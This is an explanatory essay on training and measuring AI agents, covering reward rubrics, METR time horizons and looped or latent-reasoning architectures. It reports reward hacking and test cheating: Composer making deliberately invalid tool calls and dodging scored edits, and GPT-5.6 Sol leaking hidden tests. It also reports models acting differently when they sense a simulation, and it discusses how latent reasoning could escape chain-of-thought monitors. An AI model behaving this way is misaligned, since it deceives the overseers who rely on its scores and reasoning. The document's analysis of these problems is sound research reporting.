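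Imitation has side effects that developers try to limit. *ZGCM-1* (2026) found that fine-tuning on agent trajectories alone made a model worse at interacting, and that mixing in general instruction and reasoning data prevented this. Z.ai keeps mistakes in its example trajectories but masks them, so the model learns how to recover from an error without learning to make it.

### Work that no test can check

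Tests can reward an agent only for what they check. The shop's hidden tests check that refunds lower the total, but not whether the owner could understand the agent's closing message. They cover the rule for April returns only if somebody included it.

Cursor also trains its Composer agent on the reactions of real users because, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a computer is much easier to simulate than the person who directs it. Cursor can release a new version every five hours this way. In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.3% more often after this training, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies. The approach needs a very large number of users and tasks short enough that users react soon.

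Developers without that many users write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge, usually another language model, marks as met or unmet. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) explains why good criteria are hard to write. For the shop's closing message, a fluent but wrong explanation would meet the criterion "explains the problem clearly". Requiring the words "refunds were added" would rule out correct messages with different wording. A better criterion is that the message attributes the high totals to refunds and names the affected reports.

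Rubrics can also cover what an agent must leave alone. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a reward for tool use based on such a rubric, where $c$ is the share of required criteria that the attempt meets.

| What happened in the attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| No violation | $c$ |
| Forbidden content in the output | $c$ minus a deduction |
| A forbidden or unrequested change to the environment | $0.25c - 0.25$ |
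| An attempt to reach the system behind the environment, or to inject instructions | $-0.25$ |

Under this scheme, an agent that corrects every total but edits the order file against the owner's instruction gets $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$ instead of full marks. But the rule has to be on the list, so the training covers only side effects the task's author thought of.

The evidence that rubrics work comes largely from companies with a commercial interest in the result. Paper Instruments reports that training on rubrics for finance, law, consulting and operations improved an open model on all six benchmarks tested, by 4.1 points on average. It also claims that the model outscored Claude Fable 5 on a test suite the company built, at $0.13 per task compared with $8.19. This second claim deserves little weight because the company both designed the test and sells the model. The 4.1-point gain is modest enough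 to be believable, but somebody else needs to confirm it.

Raoof and colleagues tried a set of freelance jobs, verified by a language model, as one source for reinforcement learning. The average score on three coding benchmarks barely changed, rising from 15.1% to 15.3%. However, coding benchmarks are a poor measure of what a model might learn from such jobs, and the researchers found this source more competitive on other kinds of task.

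A model can also fool the judge that scores it. *GLM-5* compares three kinds of scorer that Z.ai combines for general requests. Fixed rules are precise but cover little. Reward models that output only a number give steady scores, but the model being trained can exploit them through superficial patterns. Language models that write out an evaluation resist this better, but their scores vary more.

### Reward hacking

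Training reinforces any behavior that earns reward, including a trick that passes the check without doing the intended work. This problem is worse on harder tasks. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts at a difficult task fail, and one passes because the agent found a leftover copy of the answer. The mean reward is 0.06, so the trick's advantage (its reward minus the mean) is 0.94. On an easy task where 12 of the other 15 attempts succeed legitimately, the trick's advantage is only 0.19, the same as that of each legitimate success. Longer training also gives the model more chances to find a rare trick, and a single success can be enough to start reinforcing it.

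Cursor has published several examples from the training of Composer 2.5. In one task with a deleted feature, the model found a cache left by a type checker, worked out its format and recovered the deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a programming interface. These weren't the skills the tasks were meant to teach, though a human programmer might call the solutions resourceful.

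Training on real users also led the model to exploit the reward. Cursor at first discarded attempts with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid the negative reward. Z.ai's rule of leaving out attempts whose containers crashed is likewise safe only as long as the agent can't cause the crash. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. A rise in questions may therefore mean that the model is avoiding scored work, even if it looks like better judgement about missing information.

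Jackson and colleagues solved the first problem by counting broken calls as failures and the second by changing the reward for edits. For the synthetic tasks, Cursor uses agents that read trajectories and flag suspicious ones. Developers can also close loopholes before training starts, as Z.ai does by having an agent check each new command-line task for exploits. They can also penalise attempts to tamper with the environment, as in the table above. Otherwise, developers can fix a loophole only after somebody notices the trick, and a monitor may miss one that looks like ordinary work.

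Jackson and colleagues argue that hacking is harder to get away with when real users judge the result, because a simulated environment just records a higher score. This is partly right, but both of their examples occurred with real users, and the company's monitoring, rather than the users, caught the fall in edits. Users are also unlikely to notice a fault that does no visible harm for months.

Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says in *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast episode from the investor Sequoia Capital, that a model can sometimes tell it is in a simulated environment and then behaves differently from how it does in production. He gives no data. If he is right, developers can't assume that an agent will behave in production as it did in training, and tricks learned in such environments can also inflate estimates of how long a task an agent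 can complete.

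## Staying on course over long tasks

An agent that has learned good habits in training still has to keep them up for hundreds of steps. Suppose it gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task. It then completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, 100 steps succeed only 37% of the time. The number of steps an agent can complete with probability $s$ is

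$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps at even odds | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 37% |
| 99.93% | About 1,000 | 50% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 90% |

Raising an agent's per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would hardly change its score on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

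This calculation leaves out repair. If the shop's agent mistypes a file name, it gets an error message and tries again, which takes one extra turn. Suppose it makes a mistake in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten before they do any harm. Only 0.1% of steps then leave lasting damage, and the chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. So noticing mistakes can matter as much as avoiding them. The dangerous mistakes are those that produce no error message, such as a wrong guess about how to count April returns. A few can't be repaired even if the agent notices them at once, such as a mistaken email to 400 customers.

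### Errors that lead to more errors

The calculation also assumes that one mistake doesn't make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. A model can fail a long task because it lacks knowledge, has a bad plan or slips while carrying out a good one. To isolate the slips, they supplied both the knowledge and the plan, so the task, unlike PlanBench, didn't test planning. They gave the model a dictionary that paired words with numbers. In each turn they told it which words to look up, and it had to add their numbers to a running total.

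Larger models kept the total right for many more turns, even where small models were almost perfect on a single turn. But accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. Either the growing length of the history or the mistakes in it could explain this. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at the same later turn. Accuracy still fell somewhat with an error-free history, which suggests that length contributes. It fell further as they added more errors.

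Self-conditioning is the tendency of a model to make more errors when its earlier errors are in its context. A plausible reason is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the same way it began, so after a column of wrong sums the model is likely to write another wrong sum. Larger models still showed the effect, but reasoning models were much less prone to it.

The model in the experiment gets no feedback that its total is wrong, whereas a coding agent can run a test. The result therefore applies best to work in which mistakes stay hidden. A harness could remove failed attempts from the record, but discarding earlier reasoning also has drawbacks, as seen in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

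### METR's time horizon

Steps are a poor unit for comparing agents, because one step may be a mouse click and another a script that edits a thousand files. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed using human working time instead. Most of the team worked at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

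METR arrives at this number in three stages.

1. People with relevant expertise do the tasks against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, the first suite had 170 tasks that took between a couple of seconds and eight hours, and the testers earned extra for speed or success.
2. The agent attempts the same tasks, and a program scores the results.
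3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time $t$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^a}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon, since the formula gives one half when $t = h$, and $a$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve also gives the horizon for any other success rate.

An agent with a horizon of four hours may finish a task in ten minutes or run overnight, because the horizon doesn't measure how long the agent works. The agent also doesn't necessarily have even odds on every four-hour task, since it may nearly always succeed at some and nearly always fail at others.

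METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time a task takes humans predicted the models' success well. According to a post that accompanied the paper, agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the knowledge and skill that single steps require. That fits the argument that errors compound over many steps, but longer tasks may also contain harder steps.

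### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

If mistakes strike at random and always ruin the task, the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of human work. Success then falls like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample, with the 50% horizon as the half-life:

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested this model for METR's data. It predicts that the 80% horizon is $\log_2(1/0.8) = 0.32$ times the 50% horizon, and that the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon.

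Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't fit Ord's curve. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original suite. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.09 times the 50% horizon. These two horizons determine the model's whole logistic curve, so it can be compared with Ord's.

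| Human time for the task | Constant failure rate | METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 87% | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 33% |

The constant rate is too generous on short tasks and too harsh on long ones. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, now accepts this. He changed his mind after a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who used a slightly more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution:

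$$P(\text{success}) = e^{-(\lambda t)^\kappa}$$

With $\kappa = 1$ the failure rate is constant, and with $\kappa$ below 1 it falls as the task goes on. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model of what agents cost, gives Hamilton's estimates of $\kappa$ as about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. For the models, these values imply 80% horizons between 0.15 and 0.28 times their 50% horizons. Opus 4.5 is still below that range, since its ratio would require a $\kappa$ of about 0.48.

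One model's result is weak evidence, though. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the model solved a quarter of the two- to four-hour tasks but about half of the four- to sixteen-hour ones, a pattern that no curve falling with task length can fit. The commenter also suspects that a few odd failures on tasks of under a minute lowered the 80% horizon.

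A falling failure rate could mean that agents repair their errors or settle into a task, but a mixture of tasks would produce the same pattern. An agent that always succeeded at half of the tasks, however long they were, and failed at the other half within minutes would have a success rate close to 50% at nearly every length. All its failures would seem to come early, although it never repaired anything. METR's long tasks are different tasks from its short ones, so its success rates can't separate the two explanations. For the same reason, they don't contradict Sinha and colleagues, who measured a rising error rate within a single repeated task.

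### Where the measurements run out

METR's chart of time horizons against model release dates is one of the best-known in AI. The first paper found that the horizon doubled about every seven months, and recent accounts put the doubling time at about four months. The first five rows below follow Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the last comes from METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

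| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the model in the first ChatGPT | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | At least 16 hours |

The last two figures are much less certain than the others. To estimate the upper end of a model's confidence interval, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and it has few left. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A few weeks later, Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and the confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with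 this suite, so the figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound.

Harder tasks are slow to make because someone has to spend days working through each one to time it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a member of METR's staff doubts that colleagues can build enough similar software tasks to keep up with the agents of late 2026. The post mentions agents that have written a web browser or a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured time horizons suggested. However, such projects have unusually exact specifications, and a compiler is easy to test.

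### What to do with an agent that cheats

Cheating is another problem. In June, METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) found more of it than in any other public model that METR had run in its ReAct harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

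| How METR scores the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. The first is probably too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have solved it without cheating. The last gives credit for work that the model didn't do. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

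Training that rewards tricks is one likely cause of cheating, and METR says the prompt and the wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats. The horizon therefore partly measures whether an agent stays within its instructions. This is appropriate for the shop's owner, because an agent that rewrites the tests has failed even if it could have done the task properly.

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of its rivals, and that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the text before publication. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

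### The case against the chart

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the chart doesn't deserve its influence and provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. He says the tasks are artificial and the people who did them for comparison were a tiny, biased sample drawn from METR's own circles.

METR had already conceded much of the first point. Witkin takes his list of unrealistic features from METR's own paper: a program can score every task, no other agents take part, resources are rarely tight, and very few tasks carry a penalty for a mistake. The last feature matters most for the compounding argument. If an agent can try again without penalty, a mistake adds only a few minutes. In work where mistakes can't be undone, the same agent would have a shorter time horizon than METR reports.

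METR has also produced some of the best evidence for this objection. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that METR asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 AI-written code changes, without telling them which changes came from people. The maintainers would have rejected about half of those that had passed the automatic tests, sometimes for poor style and sometimes because the change didn't fix the fault. They also approved only 68% of human changes that the projects had accepted, and METR adjusted for this. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the 50% horizon was about 50 minutes by the automatic tests and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' judgement.

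Witkin's second point affects the horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the testers were systematically fast or slow by as much as people typically differ from one another. For Opus 4.6, that means anything from 5 to 28 hours. METR also ignores failed human attempts, which makes the models look worse than they are. Taking those attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

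The trend could still be distorted if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. The times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest, making the chart's scale uneven. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would show whether this happened.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, accepts the measurements for the sake of argument but disputes what they mean. He argues that success half the time is a low bar when unreliability is the main weakness of these systems. He also objects that the chart covers only software, and says that much of the recent gain probably comes from tools such as code interpreters rather than from the models.

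He is right about reliability. METR publishes 80% horizons, which have grown at a similar rate from a much lower level, but no 99% horizon, and one can't be estimated from the existing data. For a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a constant failure rate would put the 99% horizon at 14 minutes, while a curve as flat as the one for Opus 4.5 would put it at about 20 seconds. Measuring it directly would require a test with far fewer faulty tasks, because three among 228 would keep even a perfect agent below 99%. How much this matters depends on how easily the owner can recognise a failure.

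The argument about tools is weaker. METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol in a ReAct harness, a design from 2022. Better harnesses improve results on Terminal-Bench, but by far too little to explain a rise from minutes to hours in three years.

### Work that calls for judgement

METR's latest results address the complaint that its tasks are too tidy. On 20 November 2026 it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". It covers public models and focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Kinniment and colleagues added some tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and others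 that are more open-ended. On tasks with a clear test of success, the models are still improving exponentially.

The models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. In one task, they had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers, who scored the designs, considered none of them useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

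Models have improved even at designing evaluations: METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while those of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar is somewhat below what METR would use. The ratings also lack a scale comparable to human working time, so nobody can say how fast this ability is growing. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects such trends to remain hard to establish.

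Training is an obvious explanation, because reinforcement learning needs a score and nobody can tell within minutes whether a new research direction was a good choice. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November edition of a report on AI use in the company's research, uses records of its agents to estimate how often they complete real research tasks without help. This estimate gives an idea of the size of the gap.

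| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, then, agents at OpenAI had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a human roughly two or three hours. On METR's suite in the spring, the task length at the same odds had been 16 hours or more for one model. Success also varied with the type of task. Agents succeeded in 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

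Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from data like these that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. The first claim holds up well, even though the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI estimates how long its tasks would take, while METR times people doing them, but the estimates would have to be very wrong to close the gap. The second claim is less secure, because Naam bases it on the 80% horizon over a short period, June to October. In the table, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they can manage at that level of success more than doubled in seven months.

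METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found a similar division of labour at Anthropic, according to the summary in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff said that research there advances mainly through people working with AI assistance, and that fully autonomous contributions are still secondary but likely to grow soon.

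## Whether the architecture has to change

Nearly all the agents measured so far run on transformers that write tokens. Some researchers expect better training and better harnesses to keep improving these agents, while others think an agent needs a different kind of network. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof about written tokens rules out the simplest argument for a change, that a transformer can't carry out the necessary computations. The remaining arguments are that a transformer may need too much computation for each thought or too much data to find the right weights, and that text may be a poor way to learn how physical objects behave.

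### Thoughts without words

A language model ends each pass with a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers, which it uses to choose one token. The next pass starts from that token. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most 17 bits, whereas 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each take up 65,536 bits. Later passes can still look up intermediate results through attention, but the last layer's result reaches the first layer of the next pass only through the token.

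Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed this bottleneck with a method called Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought. An ordinary model looks up the embedding of the token it has just written, $x_{t+1} = \text{Emb}(w_t)$. Coconut skips the token and uses the hidden state as the next input:

$$x_{t+1} = h_t$$

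Training starts with written chains of thought and replaces the first step with vectors, then the first two, and so on until none of the reasoning is in words. The model still writes its answer as text.

A vector can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written step commits the model to one line of reasoning. Hao and colleagues compare reasoning with vectors to breadth-first search. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles with many dead ends, Coconut raised GPT-2's accuracy from 77.5% with written reasoning to 97.0%. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy fell from 42.9% to 34.1%, although Coconut needed about a third as many steps.

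GPT-2 dates from 2019, and later tests have still used small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduces Coconut on models with up to 4 billion weights. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes models that reason in vectors as fragile and difficult to optimise. One reason is that during training the network can process a written chain of thought all at once, but it must compute Coconut's vectors in order because each depends on the one before. Reinforcement learning also becomes harder, because GRPO needs attempts that differ and a model that feeds back its hidden state produces the same vectors every time unless the program adds noise.

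Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, describes a milder version from August 2026, the "full-bandwidth transformer", which keeps the tokens but mixes the last hidden state into the embedding of the new token. In a model with a billion weights, this shortened the written reasoning on mathematics problems without reducing accuracy, but the effect disappeared after instruction tuning.

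### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer does more computation before it writes each token, by sending its intermediate results through the same group of layers several times. Geiping and colleagues trained a well-known example for *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). It has 3.5 billion weights and learned from 800 billion tokens. Two initial layers turn the text into a representation $e$, four shared layers $R$ update a state $s$, and two final layers turn the state into probabilities for the next token. The middle part runs $r$ times:

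$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad i = 1, \dots, r$$

Each pass receives $e$ again, so the original input stays available. The number of passes varied during training, so the trained model can run with 8, 32 or 64. With 32 passes, every token goes through 132 layers, although the model stores only eight.

Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, levelled off after about eight passes, while performance on mathematics and programming kept improving with more. That fits another experiment Raschka describes, in which looping improved multi-step mathematics but left the amount of stored information nearly unchanged. Geiping and colleagues call their model a proof of concept.

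*Loop the Loopies!* (2026) lists more than a dozen successors and describes looping as a third way to scale, alongside more weights and more training data. The largest model in the table below is Z.ai's GLM-5.4, which the Russian-language news site kv.by covered in November 2026 (*Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4*).

| Model | Weights | Shared layers | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues (2025) | 3.5 billion | 4 | 32 on average in training |
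| Ouro (ByteDance, 2025) | 2.6 billion | 48 | 4 |
| Nanbeige 4.2 (July 2026) | 3 billion | 22 | 2 |
| GLM-5.4 (November 2026) | 750 billion | 28 | 2 |

The newer models loop much less. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass improved the model too little to justify the computation, and that more passes made training less stable. According to *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026), running current looped models with more passes also doesn't reliably improve them. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) tries to make each pass more useful by training a model on the results of its own runs with more passes.

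The savings are also smaller than some reports suggest. Kahn (2026) writes in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that looped transformers can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, but cites no study. Running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different layers once, and needs an equally large cache. Looping mainly saves the memory for the weights. Raschka's best evidence is SMELT, a September 2026 study that compared looped and ordinary models with roughly equal computation per token, numbers of weights and cache sizes. The looped models, with up to 54 billion weights, needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well.

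Z.ai reports that looped models trained from scratch did worse in its tests than ordinary ones given equal compute. It therefore adapted GLM-5, which was already trained, to run part of its network twice. In a version with 30 billion weights, this noticeably improved performance for about 10% more training compute. The company says GLM-5.4 is comparable to models with 2 to 3 trillion weights, but there are no independent tests yet. The model tends to reason and check itself for too long, so the second pass has evidently not replaced written reasoning.

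### Very small networks for puzzles

Loops have produced their most striking results in tiny networks that solve only puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from June 2025, has 27 million weights, about 1/25,000 as many as DeepSeek-R1. It takes in an unsolved grid, such as a Sudoku, and outputs the solution. A slow transformer module sets the direction for many quick updates by a fast one. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) presents this brain-inspired hierarchy as an alternative to chains of thought. HRM scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, the original ARC puzzles, after training on only 1,000 tasks.

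*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, from the benchmark's organiser, ARC Prize, examines the source of this score. HRM scored 32% on hidden tasks and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to the summary in *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*. The hierarchy mattered little, since an ordinary transformer of similar size did almost as well. Much of the performance came from an outer loop in which the network refines its previous result. HRM had also trained on the worked examples from the evaluation puzzles, and most of its score came from memorising how to solve those particular puzzles. Training on other puzzles helped only a little.

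Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, kept the loop and dropped the hierarchy. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a single network $f$ with two layers and 7 million weights. It works with the question $x$, its current answer $y$ and a set of working numbers $z$:

$$z \leftarrow f(x, y, z) \;\; (n \text{ times}), \qquad y \leftarrow f(y, z)$$

TRM repeats this up to 16 times and can correct its earlier answer each time. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, higher than DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

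That comparison favors TRM, because the language models got each puzzle in a prompt, while TRM had trained only on puzzles of this kind. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) adds that the results depend on many altered copies of each puzzle and on combining several answers at test time. TRM shows that repeated refinement can make up for having far fewer weights when the task is narrow and exactly defined. But TRM can't read the shop owner's message, and nobody has shown that repeated refinement keeps this advantage in a network that can.

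### LeCun's separate modules

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025 and then co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, wants a larger change. His position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) divides an agent, such as a robot that has to put a cup on a shelf, into modules.

- Perception turns the camera image into an estimate of the current state, $s_0$.
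- The world model predicts the next state from a state and an action, $s_{t+1} = P(s_t, a_t)$.
- The cost module gives each state a number that is high for bad states, such as a broken cup. Part of it is fixed, and part is a learned forecast of later costs.
- The actor looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total predicted cost:

$$\min_{a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t)$$

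A short-term memory stores states and costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand. LeCun's actor chooses each action by solving a small optimisation problem, whereas the model in a language agent outputs an action directly. The actor can also learn quick reactions from the plans it has worked out. The paper reports no experiments.

The hardest part to build is the world model. A model that predicts video pixel by pixel has to guess how every leaf on a tree will move, which is impossible and also useless to a robot carrying a cup. LeCun therefore proposed a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a representation of what is missing instead of the pixels. In a slightly simplified form, training minimises

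$$L = \big\lVert P_\phi(E_\theta(x), m) - E_{\bar\theta}(y) \big\rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is the visible part of a video, $y$ is the hidden part and $m$ is the position of the hidden part. The encoder $E$ turns video into lists of numbers, and the predictor $P$ predicts the list for the hidden part from the list for the visible part. Because the encoder also produces the target, the encoder can omit the leaves.

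The encoder could also leave out everything by outputting the same numbers for every video. Prediction would then be perfect but useless, a failure known as collapse. The usual way to prevent this is to compute the target with a second encoder, $E_{\bar\theta}$, whose weights slowly follow the first one's and receive no training signal. LeJEPA (Balestriero and LeCun, November 2025) replaces the second encoder with a penalty that makes the representations spread out in a bell-shaped distribution, which a constant output can't do.

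### Planning with V-JEPA 2

Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) is the largest test of the idea on robots. Its encoder, with about a billion weights, learned from over a million hours of internet video. Meta then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings to predict how the scene changes after a given movement. The robot chooses each movement to reach a goal given as a photograph.

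1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal photograph into representations.
2. The program draws several hundred candidate movements at random.
3. For each one, the predictor estimates the resulting representation, and the program measures its distance from the goal.
4. The program draws new candidates close to the best ones and repeats the comparison several times.
5. The robot makes the best movement, takes a new image and starts again.

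This takes about 16 seconds per movement. In two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, the arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and a box in 65%. Octo, a robot model that learns by imitation, succeeded in 15% and 10% of attempts, respectively. However, V-JEPA 2 needed extra photographs of the intermediate stages for these tasks, and its success depended on the camera's position.

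In March 2026 LeCun and colleagues published LeWorldModel, which learns its encoder and predictor together from raw images. It has about 15 million weights and trains on a single GPU in a few hours. On simulated control tasks it planned up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained encoders and performed competitively.

None of this specifies the agent's goals. A photograph can show where a cup belongs, but not whether April returns should reduce March's total. In LeCun's design, someone has to express that rule as a cost function, and developers who write rewards for language agents already face the same difficulty.

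### How strong is the case for change?

The best argument for changing the architecture comes from physical prediction. A robot can't try ten ways of holding a glass and keep the one that doesn't break it, and 62 hours of recordings is very little data for the results V-JEPA 2 achieved. LeCun also compares language models with a four-year-old, who has been awake for some 16,000 hours. If the eyes deliver about two megabytes a second, the child has taken in roughly $10^{14}$ bytes, about as much as a very large collection of training text. He concludes that learning from text alone will never be enough. But this comparison supports training on video, which a transformer can also do. V-JEPA 2's encoder and predictor are themselves transformers, as are HRM's two modules, so these proposals mainly change how transformers are arranged and trained.

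Reducing the computation per thought is so far a weaker argument for changing the architecture. Coconut used fewer steps but lost accuracy on mathematics, and looping saved at most 18% of training computation in the fairest comparison. *Solve the Loop* cites a report that training a recurrent model can take as much raw computation as training an ordinary model ten times its size.

The existing design has kept improving, as the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 shows. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) attributes progress mainly to more computing power and regards most new algorithms as discoveries made along the way. Pachocki has a stake in this view as chief scientist of OpenAI, which has invested heavily in scale, but no proposal described here has beaten a leading language model at general agent work.

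Still, the transformer changed between 2023 and 2026. Developers have added sparse attention and state-space layers, and Google is experimenting with layers that learn at several speeds. GLM-5.4 uses looping, and GPT-6 Astra may too. The transformer seems much more likely to keep changing one modification at a time than to be replaced.

### Keeping the reasoning readable

Some of these modifications would take away a safety tool. Developers use other models to read an agent's chain of thought for signs that it intends to break a rule. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. According to Kahn, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that chains of thought were one of the few ways to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

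Monitoring a model's chain of thought works partly because of a limit in the architecture. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) explains that transformers have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks and have trouble leaving information out even when told to. Coconut completely removes the need to write reasoning out, since it could continue for thousands of steps without writing a word. A looped model still has to write a token after a limited number of passes, so how much reasoning it can hide depends on that number.

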